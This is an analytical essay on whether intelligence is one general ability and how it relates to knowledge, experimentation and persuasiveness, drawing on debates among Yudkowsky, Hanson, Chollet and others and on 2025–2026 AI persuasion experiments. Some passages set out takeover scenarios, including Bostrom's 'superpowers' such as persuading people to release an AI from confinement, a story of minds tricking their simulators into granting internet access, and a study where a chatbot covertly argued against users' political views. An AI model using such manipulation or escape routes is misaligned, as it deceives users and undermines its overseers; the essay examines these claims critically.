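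The contingent reading has no close equivalent among theories of human intelligence, because nobody designs people to do well on a whole set of tests. The history of AI gives some support to both readings. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, but language models trained to predict the next word in ordinary web text began to beat specialised programs at a wide range of language tasks.

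The author sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and on models that carry out tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would make less sense if general progress improved performance in those industries anyway. But the author notes that developers might spend this money even if such training improved performance on other tasks too.

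A more direct test would be to find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure that models have not seen the answers in training, and check whether scores on it follow the general factor. Models with high general scores should do well in the deep world, even though nobody prepared them for the task, but their lead should shrink or disappear in the contingent world. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual for a model. Well-known benchmarks are also not a fair sample, because benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them.

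The answer affects how well people can infer one ability from another. If the world is deep, a large improvement in coding is a reason to suspect that models have also improved at things nobody has tested. If it is contingent, that improvement is little evidence about abilities that developers have not worked on. Surprises would then be less likely, but there would be no lower limit on what AI could eventually do. The author expects abilities to keep improving across the board in the contingent world too, as long as developers can afford to work on all of them.

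### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence. They criticise the "linear model", in which all intelligent beings rank from less to more intelligent and AI is expected to progress from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence in terms of achieving goals in various environments, but they deny that there is any correct way to list or weight those goals and environments. A different but about equally plausible set of weights would give the same system a very different score, just as changing the reference machine can in Legg and Hutter's formula.

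Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI's "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with failures that few people would make. In one of their examples, researchers can make an image-labelling program mislabel a picture completely by altering it in ways that people can't see. Critics took this as proof that the programs understood nothing, but later experiments found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that are invisible to us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that people lack general intelligence.

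They are right that the weights are arbitrary, but they accept that a single scale loses much information only to the extent that different abilities correlate weakly. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that people's intellectual skills do. The average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 between mental tests is evidence against that view, and the correlations for AI models are mostly higher still. When correlations are high, a model that leads on most benchmarks will stay ahead under most sets of weights. A single scale can therefore rank AI models against each other fairly well. It is much less suitable for comparing AI with people, who have different strengths.

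The clearest recent evidence of that difference comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), for which Google researchers wrote 544 questions that should be easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar versions. The researchers used only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, and kept a group only if at least three out of four people had solved its original question.

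The best five of 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under a stricter rule, a model passed a group of four question versions only if it answered every version correctly on all four tries. The same five models then averaged 86%, and the weakest model fell from 69% to 19%.

Some of this drop is inevitable, since even a low error rate adds up over 16 tries. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time. If its mistakes had been random, it would have passed about 70% of the groups, but it passed 92%, so its mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. Mistakes can also be hard to predict from results on similar questions. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while failures on the other three versions were rare, although human checkers had found no relevant difference between the versions.

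About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging their positions. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people but among those where the models were least accurate. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The exact figure means little, because the people and the models answered different selections of questions, and Kelly and colleagues had written all of them to make models fail. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with a single scale of difficulty for both people and models.

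These results don't show that the best models are worse than people at easy questions. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' accuracy on a single try. Each person answered each question only once, so nobody knows how people would have done under the stricter rule. The models are also improving quickly. An earlier version of Astra passed 83% of the groups, nine percentage points below the current version.

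The exam is fairly close to the test that Epoch's author wanted, because its questions are new and most of them remain private. Each company's more powerful models generally did better than its cheaper ones, which fits the deep reading, though there were exceptions. But Kelly and colleagues chose questions that a model had already failed, so the exam is not a fair sample of unusual tasks either.

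Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to keep its uneven profile, and they think it is much more likely to become superhuman in many areas than in virtually all of them. If a system does surpass people in every area, it will rank above them however we weight those areas, so Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't need a single scale. "Human-level" is harder to define without one, because a system that is superhuman at deduction and unreliable at counting can be above or below human level, depending on how much counting matters.

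## Separating intelligence from knowledge

A mind could be very good at solving unfamiliar problems and still know very little. Forecasts that an AGI would master some field in days or weeks often assume that its reasoning would make up for any knowledge it lacked. That is more plausible in fields where people can work out new facts from what they already know than in fields where they have to make new observations.

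### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

In the early 1940s, the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed that Spearman's general factor combined two abilities. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems, such as finding the rule behind an unfamiliar series of shapes. Crystallised intelligence is the ability to use knowledge and skills already acquired, as in a vocabulary test. Cattell thought that people build up crystallised intelligence by using their fluid intelligence to learn.

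He wanted to explain why scores on different tests change differently over a lifetime. People tend to get worse at unfamiliar problems from early adulthood, but their vocabulary holds up or grows for decades. Brain damage in adults can also impair reasoning about new problems while sparing well-practised skills. If all the tests measured one ability, we would expect the scores to fall together.

The boundary between intelligence and knowledge isn't sharp, because people also learn ways of reasoning. Somebody who knows algebra can solve new problems that a cleverer person who never learned it can't. A mind with no knowledge would lack these methods as well as facts.

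### What a fast reasoner could learn from little data

Yudkowsky thinks that a good enough reasoner could learn far more from a little evidence than people expect. His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to flicker, one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, so each flicker carries one bit. The message stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks. Scientists study it for years and conclude that it either shows objects in a five-dimensional space or encodes a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to fixed rules.

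More messages follow at ten-year intervals, which turn out to be frames of a film. The senders are slow and rather dim aliens who are running our universe as a computer simulation. People work out the aliens' physics and psychology, pretend to be stupid, and persuade them to provide internet access. They then trick one alien into mixing chemicals that assemble themselves into tiny machines. All this takes three days for the aliens but half a billion years for the humans.

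The humans in the story represent an AI that thinks much faster than its makers. Yudkowsky takes the story to show that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He says a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

He accepts that finite data limits what a mind can infer. On average, each extra bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But twenty bits could still, in principle, pick out one possibility from about a million, and forty bits one from about a trillion. An ordinary photograph contains millions of bits, so this limit alone gives little reassurance.

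The harder limit is that data carry no information about anything they don't correlate with. Newton's theory and general relativity predict almost exactly the same fall for an apple, so a webcam could not detect the difference. A superintelligence watching webcam film of the apple might therefore think of general relativity without being able to tell whether it was true. The film would also be almost useless for finding out which molecules damage the human liver.

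Even in the story, people depend on new observations. A whole civilisation thinks for years without settling which of the two theories is right, but the first 128 bits of the second message count heavily against the cellular automaton theory. After the third message, the physicists have to make a major change to their equations. The characters have little data about the aliens at first, but they begin with centuries of mathematics and science, and they later read the aliens' physics papers and use the aliens' laboratories.

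### Hanson's case for content

The economist Robin Hanson thinks ability comes mostly from a large stock of particular knowledge. He and Yudkowsky debated this on their shared blog in 2008, as part of a dispute over whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects those posts and a second debate from 2011.

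Hanson drew on the experience of the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, who had built a self-improving program called Eurisko. Lenat concluded that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they had so little knowledge. He therefore started Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand until the system had enough to learn by reading. Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible.

Yudkowsky called most of what Cyc contained "fake knowledge". He suggested replacing every English name in an AI system with a meaningless symbol and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc could do very little, because nothing connected its symbols to the world. He added that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, so a mind needs the right machinery before it can absorb facts. Hanson called this a bad test of Cyc, because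 people couldn't hold a conversation either if somebody replaced all their words with random symbols.

By 2011, Hanson thought the main question was how many powerful insights into thinking in general remained undiscovered. If there were many, an AI that found one could use it to find the next, and soon learn faster than everybody else combined. Yudkowsky argued that such insights probably existed, citing the general factor in human intelligence and human domination of chimpanzees. Hanson replied that the general factor had other possible explanations, such as abilities that help each other, and he thought humans had pulled ahead of chimpanzees because language let them accumulate discoveries. He also cited research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements.

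Hanson compared minds to cities. A city works well by getting a great many details right, so nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to produce a design so good that everyone moves there. In a 2011 blog post, "The Betterness Explosion", he suggested that "intelligence" can similarly be a name for being better at everything. If people use the word that way, saying that an AGI is intelligent doesn't explain why it would master chemistry, because being good at chemistry is already part of what the word means.

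Language models give each side some support. Much of their ability comes from the enormous amount of text they were trained on, as Hanson might have expected. But a general learning method extracted the knowledge from that text, so nobody had to enter it by hand. Although Hanson had said that serious AI projects should want to import Cyc's knowledge if Lenat was right about the importance of knowledge, the developers of the leading language models relied on ordinary text instead.

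### Surroundings and experiments

In "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017), François Chollet argues that a person's ability depends on their body, upbringing, tools and society as well as their brain and knowledge. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he writes. He expects that a superhuman brain in a human body would achieve little more than a clever person does today. If a better brain were enough, he says, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have exceptional power.

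Yudkowsky responds in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this is weak evidence because people differ too little from one another, which also weakens Grace's comparison of incomes. We could not have inferred from the cleverest chimpanzees that no human would ever walk on the Moon. This is a good answer to the argument from IQ. But the people who went to the Moon had rockets and centuries of recorded science, so the example does not show what a superhuman brain could do without them.

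Chollet also argues that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, because no method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that some methods work on a much wider range of *realistic* problems than others. One of his examples is Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to predict a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

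(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

General learning ability can do nearly as well as specific knowledge after a modest amount of experience. Suppose a coin lands heads 73% of the time. Someone who already knows this can predict well from the first toss. Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of heads from past tosses, starts at 50%, but after 73 heads in 100 tosses it gives 74 ÷ 102, or about 72.5%. If the coin instead lands heads only 7% of the time, the rule's estimate will move towards 7%, while anyone who keeps predicting 73% will be badly wrong.

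But no amount of thought could move the rule's estimate from 50% to 73% before the first toss. A better reasoner can learn more from the same tosses, for example by noticing that heads and tails alternate, which Laplace's rule doesn't take into account. But it also can't find that pattern until the coin has been tossed.

Yudkowsky's most impressive example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no human games and surpassed all human knowledge of Go in three days. He sees no strong reason why a general AI couldn't do the same with scientific research. Go is an unusually easy case, however, because its rules determine exactly what each move does, so AlphaGo Zero could get all the experience it needed by playing millions of games against itself. An AI studying human cells couldn't get all the experience it needed this way, because nobody has a complete set of rules for how a cell works.

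The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes this kind of objection in *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008). "Thinkism" is his name for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He criticises a scenario in which an AI works out how proteins fold within hours, emails orders to laboratories, and has advanced nanotechnology a few days later. Kelly agrees that AI could greatly speed up science, but suggests that thinking may be only a small part of it. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and he says that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a particle collider. Kelly (2017) repeats the argument in an essay that calls superhuman AI a kind of myth.

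He overstates the point about physicists, who can find new things in old data. AlphaFold shows how useful old data can be. It can predict in minutes a protein structure that might have taken a laboratory months or years to determine. It could replace many new experiments because its developers trained it on well over 100,000 structures that biologists had already determined through good experiments.

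Yudkowsky also argues against Chollet that a problem may require some experience without requiring a lot, and that gathering it may take three days instead of three decades. This is true, and it applies to Kelly's argument too, so the only way to find out how much experience a problem requires is to examine that problem.

### Developing a drug

Suppose a company uses a very capable AI to develop a pill that prevents second heart attacks.

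| Step | What better thinking could speed up | What still needs observation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target, such as a protein involved in the disease | Finding neglected clues in published research | Whether acting on the target helps, if nobody has tried it |
| Designing a molecule | Searching through possible designs | Whether chemists can make it and it behaves as predicted |
| Testing in cells and animals | Choosing fewer and more informative experiments | How the cells and animals react |
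| Testing safety in people | Choosing doses and spotting warning signs | Side effects that nobody could predict |
| Testing whether it works | Designing the trial and analysing the results | How many patients have another heart attack |

If the project normally took 12 years, with 4 spent thinking and 8 waiting for results, an AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need 8 years to finish it, which is only 1.5 times as fast. Yudkowsky accepts this kind of limit. He guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, research might speed up only fiftyfold.

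But this calculation assumes that the company runs the same experiments as before, and better thinking could make many of them unnecessary. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If an AI chose candidates so well that half of them succeeded, the company would test an average of two drugs for each success instead of ten. Each successful trial would still take just as long, but the company would avoid most of the failures. An AI could also help the company run more experiments at the same time.

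The final step is the hardest to shorten. To learn whether the pill prevents heart attacks over five years, doctors have to follow patients for five years, unless some earlier sign reliably predicts the outcome. They do use such signs, including cholesterol levels, but need past trials to know which to trust. In 2006 Pfizer abandoned torcetrapib, a drug that raised "good" cholesterol as intended, because more patients died when they took it. A detailed simulation of the body might have predicted the deaths, but as The Technium points out, researchers also have to test simulations against real bodies, and they can't speed up how those bodies respond.

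### Reasoning and knowledge in language models

A benchmark score can mix reasoning with knowledge. A model might get a chemistry question wrong because it doesn't know a fact or because it can't follow the argument. A method called ADeLe tries to separate these causes by rating what each question demands on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and five areas of knowledge. The ADeLe Team then compares a model's success on questions at different levels of each scale, controlling for other demands that could affect the result.

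The ADeLe Team used this method to draw up ability profiles for 15 language models, then used the profiles to predict which questions each model would get right, including on new kinds of task. Given one question GPT-4o got right and another it got wrong, the predictions gave the first a higher chance of success about 85% of the time on new tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. The figures for the other models were between 73% and 84%. The team says that using many scales predicts performance substantially better than using one, which is some evidence that the abilities are separate.

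This is compatible with a general factor in models' scores. As the ADeLe Team notes, factor analysis can't detect an ability that nearly all the models share or nearly all lack, because it works from the differences between them. The team also found that in nine of the 14 benchmarks it examined, the questions tested none of the abilities the designers said they were testing. A high score on a "reasoning" benchmark may therefore be poor evidence of reasoning.

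The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 also suggest that on-the-spot reasoning and general knowledge can develop separately, since reasoning improved far more than knowledge. But the models differed in many other ways, so this was not a controlled experiment.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, came closer to separating intelligence from knowledge. The company took a model that had already learned from a large amount of text and trained it further by rewarding correct answers to problems, without giving it worked solutions to copy. The model's score on a difficult mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to over 70%, so its reasoning had improved greatly with little new factual material.

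DeepSeek's comparison of two OpenAI models shows the same separation. The test of knowledge consisted of short factual questions.

| Model | Mathematics competition | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 38.2% |
| o1-mini, a small reasoning model | 63.6% | 7.0% |

The better reasoner, o1-mini, recalled far fewer of the facts. But it had learned a great deal of mathematics from its training data, so it was not an example of a system that reasons well with almost no knowledge.

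To master a new field, an AI would also have to learn from its own experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. In July 2026 there was little evidence that they learned from their mistakes. GPT-6 Astra, which appeared two months later, did learn the games in ARC-AGI-3 when software preserved its reasoning. But those games are much simpler than a laboratory science, and they respond immediately to every move.

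### What quick mastery would require

None of the main definitions of AGI implies that it would master a field quickly. ARC Prize's definition requires AGI to learn as efficiently as a human, but a human takes many years to become a surgeon. An AGI might learn surgery sooner if it thought faster or if many copies shared what they learned, but the definition requires neither. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition requires the general knowledge of a well-educated adult, which leaves out most of what a specialist knows.

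Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho of Epoch AI make a related complaint about forecasts of nanotechnology, near-light-speed spacecraft and Dyson swarms (huge collections of solar panels around a star). According to Epoch AI's summary of their July 2026 essay, they argue that such forecasts often rely only on AI becoming more capable, without seriously analysing how hard the technology is to build. They recommend "exploratory engineering", in which forecasters state their assumptions about AI's abilities and work out what building the technology would require. The forecasts could still be right, since a proper analysis might find that some of these technologies are easier to build than they look.

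Quick mastery is most believable where tests are fast and cheap. In software security, for example, a program can often check a suspected flaw within seconds. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model's release. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI is finding vulnerabilities on a large scale, although the count alone can't show how many AI found.

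Nanotechnology is a harder case. Yudkowsky suggested in his debate with Hanson that an AI might develop it by ordering custom proteins over the internet, with each order taking 72 hours. At that rate, the AI could complete two rounds of experiments in a week and ten in a month. It could test many designs in each round, but it would need the results of one round to improve the designs for the next. Predicting success within a week therefore assumes that two rounds would be enough, which depends on the chemistry as well as on the AI's intelligence.

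## Separating intelligence from persuasiveness and insight into people

An AI without a body needs people to run its experiments and fill its orders, and many stories about dangerous AI assume that it could persuade them to do so. In Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message", for example, the humans persuade the slow-witted aliens to give them internet access. Such stories seldom explain where the persuasiveness comes from and assume that it comes with intelligence. Until recently people could only argue about whether it does, but researchers have now tested the persuasiveness of language models on tens of thousands of people.

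### Book smarts and charisma

Yudkowsky and Soares count charisma as part of intelligence. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they define intelligence as "the property that separates humans from mice", which covers an orator's power to move a crowd to tears as well as the engineering that took people to the Moon. An artificial intelligence in this sense would have social skills as well as technical ones. They are responding to people who doubt the power of intelligence, who often point out that charismatic politicians and pop stars do better in life than clever people with no social skills. Yudkowsky (2007) had already objected in *The Power of Intelligence* that charisma comes from the brain too.

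This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine could only ever have book smarts, because if brains produce charisma, a machine might too. But having one ability that the brain produces doesn't guarantee having another. The brain also controls balance, and we don't expect a great mathematician to be a good tightrope walker. The best language models can solve very hard mathematics problems and still miscount the objects in a picture, so a machine can evidently gain some of the abilities that separate people from mice well before the rest.

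The essay *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues against the broad definition. If intelligence means whatever makes somebody powerful, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. The essay points out that "the physicists are not running the world", so the most powerful people don't have the most intelligence if the word means skill with abstract ideas.

Another essay, *intelligence as privilege escalation*, suggests two reasons for this. Charisma relies on mental skills that people don't usually think of as intelligence, so politicians may be cleverer than they look. Voters may also prefer a leader with simple principles to a brilliant schemer, because they can more easily check whether such a leader is serving their interests. The second reason could also apply to AI, since people might be less likely to trust what a system told them if they knew it was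 a superb strategist.

### Bostrom's superpowers

Bostrom treats social skill as one ability among several. His book *Superintelligence* lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI to take over the world:

- intelligence amplification, or making itself more intelligent
- strategising, or planning to reach distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation, which includes persuading people to let it out of confinement
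- hacking
- technology research
- economic productivity, which would bring it money to spend on influence.

Bostrom argues that a system with one of these superpowers could use it to get the others. Intelligence amplification is the obvious route, since a system that could improve its own mind could make itself better at the rest. But a system that was only good at strategy might also do this, perhaps by getting its programmers to work hardest on improving that system. He is unsure whether a system with some of the superpowers could long remain unable to acquire the rest.

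The argument is more convincing about results than about abilities. A system that earned a great deal of money could hire persuasive people and would have little need to be persuasive itself. Becoming persuasive is harder, because a system has to learn how people react, and it can't learn that by planning alone. Language models start with an advantage because they are trained on an enormous amount of text in which people argue, flatter and comfort one another. We can't assume that a system trained mainly on something else, such as protein structures, would share that advantage.

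### The cat and the forecast

Cegłowski, the programmer who accused AI safety arguments of definition tricks, made his case in the talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He complains that "general intelligence" can mean reasoning like a human, designing AI, using language well, predicting the future, or understanding and modelling how people behave. He is particularly suspicious of the idea that a clever enough mind could simulate any less clever one, however different the two were.

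Cegłowski's example is Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking could learn everything about cats, but he couldn't talk the cat into the carrier if it didn't want to go. Cegłowski expects readers to object that Hawking was disabled, and he answers that an AI on a server would have no body and would also have to get what it wanted by talking. A strong and healthy Einstein could grab the cat, but he would be using muscle, and he might still fail. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to wipe out the emus that were troubling farmers, because the birds scattered.

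The comparison with cats is weakest on persuasion, the point that matters most, because cats don't understand sentences. Nobody can give a cat a reason, make it a promise or lie to it, whereas people respond to all of these. Cegłowski is right that a large gap in intelligence doesn't guarantee understanding, but we can test whether a particular machine can persuade people.

In October 2023, Sam Altman forecast that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Krywko (2025), in *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*, omits the second "superhuman" and reports him as saying that superhuman persuasion would come well before general intelligence. That version is bolder, because by most definitions AGI is only about as capable as people. In either version, Altman disagrees with Cegłowski about how hard persuasion is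 for a machine. He also separates persuasion from general intelligence, so if he is right, a system could be a dangerous persuader without being AGI.

### Emotional intelligence in people

People who do well on IQ tests tend to be only somewhat better than average at understanding others. Psychologists measure emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise, understand and manage emotions, with tests that have better and worse answers. In pooled results from many studies, scores on these tests have a correlation of roughly 0.3 with general mental ability. The correlation is roughly 0.25 for a test in which people judge what somebody is feeling from a photograph of the eyes. We would expect both correlations to be much higher if social skill came automatically with intelligence.

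These correlations are positive but lower than the average of 0.45 to 0.50 between ordinary mental tests. With a correlation of 0.3, general ability accounts for about 9% of the variance in emotional intelligence. Someone cleverer than 98% of people would, on average, have more emotional intelligence than about 73% of people.

Knowing how somebody feels is also different from being able to charm them. *Quick Thinkers Are Charismatic*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research in which people answered general knowledge questions and did simple visual tasks as fast as they could. The faster ones seemed more charismatic to their friends, whatever their IQ. William von Hippel, one of the researchers, concludes that social intelligence requires an "ability to execute" as well as knowing the right thing to do. If so, machines might be charming partly because they are fast.

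All this evidence comes from comparing people with each other. It suggests that reasoning and social skill are partly separate in humans, but a language model learns both differently from humans and could be better or worse at persuasion than we would expect from its reasoning.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the table shows how much further each kind of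 persuader moved people's ratings than this chat did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The tournament had started with 1,154 people. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. Of the people who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

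Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed somebody's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards, the debaters wrote longer messages with more facts. In comparisons within each experiment, the AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points, but their own persuasiveness improved so little that the change could be chance.

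In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The canvassers came from a company that had raised over £800,000 for that charity. They increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence, and the AI increased them by an average of 21.3 pence.

In text conversations, Altman's forecast seems to have come true. The results also count against Cegłowski's idea that a machine's mind would be too foreign to persuade anybody, although he was thinking of a much bigger gap in intelligence than the one between these models and people.

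Humans and AI were more evenly matched in *This House Debates AI* (2026), which entered a language model in Oxford-style debates. Independent raters picked the winners from anonymised transcripts. The model won 51.2% of its debates and came sixth out of 21 debaters on average score. It beat the humans on clarity and confidence but was about level with them on evidence, originality and how convincing it was. Its arguments were no better than an expert's, so when a model is much more persuasive than people in conversation, the reason may be something other than better arguments.

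### The role of reasoning

An AI might persuade people because it reasons better, knows more, writes faster or understands the person it is talking to. Each explanation implies something different about what a more intelligent system could do.

If reasoning were the main cause, we would expect larger models to be much more persuasive, since they tend to score higher on the general factor. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. The method was much the same as in the 2026 experiments, but without human persuaders. On average, models trained with ten times as much computing were 1.59 points more persuasive. Among models that AI companies had finished training using their own methods, there was no reliable gain.

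Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, can affect a model's persuasiveness more than its size does. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were about the same size but had different post-training, and the newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computing, a developer would need about 160 times as much computing to get the same improvement by making the model larger. The new post-training could also have improved the model's reasoning, so the comparison doesn't completely separate reasoning from persuasion.

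Hackenburg and his colleagues came closer to separating persuasiveness from intelligence. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from 56,283 earlier conversations, how much a reply would change somebody's mind. A second model then wrote at least a dozen possible replies at each turn, and the predictor chose the one it rated most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The small model became no better at reasoning. But the predictor was a large model, so the experiment does not show that a weak system can be this persuasive without help. When they instead trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, the models gained only 0.26 points, which could be chance.

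Leading models also differ in persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven of them in experiments with 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. All this suggests that general ability helps a model persuade, but that the only way to know how persuasive it is is to measure that directly.

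### Facts, true and false

The 2025 experiments also gave models different instructions. The basic instruction, "Be as persuasive as you can", moved people by 8.34 points on average. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.60. Some techniques from psychology did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal experience. Across the instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points.

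Many of the claims were false, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that knowledge makes AI persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. *How do AI models persuade?*, an account of the study by AISI, the UK institute that led it, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material. However, a model that was told to make things up was no more persuasive than one that wasn't.

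In the 2026 experiments, listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The number of false claims a persuader made was barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had made things up. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

A persuader of this kind needs many plausible things to say and a listener who doesn't check them. Wide reading supplies plausible things to say, so knowledge in a loose sense helps, but we can't infer from a model's success that it knows the subject well. It might also do worse against people who know the subject well. There is some evidence for this, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

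### Speed

The AI's most obvious advantage over the debaters was how much it wrote. Its average reply was 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much this mattered by making the AI wait about as long as the debaters had and keep its messages about as short. Its lead over the coached debaters then disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way. The number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

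Speed doesn't fully explain AI's persuasiveness. Even at human speed, AI was as persuasive as debaters who were among the best in the world. They had about 16 hours of paid preparation, roughly half of it coaching, and moved people about twice as far as ordinary online workers did. However, AI needed more facts to match them. The coached debaters made roughly four or five checkable claims per conversation, judging by the reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%. Either each extra claim adds less, or the debaters made up for having fewer claims in some other way. The experiment also changed message length and delay together, so it can't show which mattered more.

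Nobody would force an AI to type slowly in the real world, so the cause of its persuasive advantage matters little to someone losing an argument with it, but it matters more for forecasts. People can read only so much in fifteen minutes, so an advantage that depends on how much the AI writes probably can't grow much further, however intelligent AI becomes, while an advantage that depended on understanding people deeply might have more room to grow.

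### Insight into a particular person

In stories about manipulative AI, the AI often finds the one thing that will work on its victim. The nearest test of this is personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for holding it. They trained others on conversations accompanied by the same kind of information and details such as age, sex and party, and in some cases used all of this to choose the most promising reply. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method increased it by as much as one point.

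Argyle et al. (2025) likewise found little evidence that tailoring a message to its reader, or letting the reader interact with the AI, was much more persuasive than a generic message. But in larger experiments, Hackenburg's team found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from it. A conversation lets a model answer the objections a person raises, which is a modest kind of insight, but it also lets the model present many more facts.

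People felt that the AI understood them, and those who could donate to Save the Children rated it as more empathetic than the professional canvassers. But such ratings may be a poor measure of insight. When it had to write short, slow messages, the same AI scored 6.8 points lower out of 100 on making people feel understood. Some of what felt like understanding must therefore have come from the length or speed of its replies.

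Still, these experiments are a weak test of insight. The models had only a few demographic details and a paragraph of opinion, much less than a close friend knows or a chatbot might learn from a year of someone's private questions. The results count against the idea that current models can work out a stranger's weak spots from a short profile, but they provide little evidence about what a model could do with much better information.

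### Persuasion in everyday use

In most of these studies, people agreed to have a political conversation and were paid for it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion measures how opinions change when people have no choice about hearing the message.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion in conditions closer to normal life. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and 3,160 American voters used it for their own purposes. After four weeks, the chatbot began secretly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, raising the subject only when it could do so naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some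 of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical amount written about basic income | 54 words per conversation in which it came up | 212 words |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
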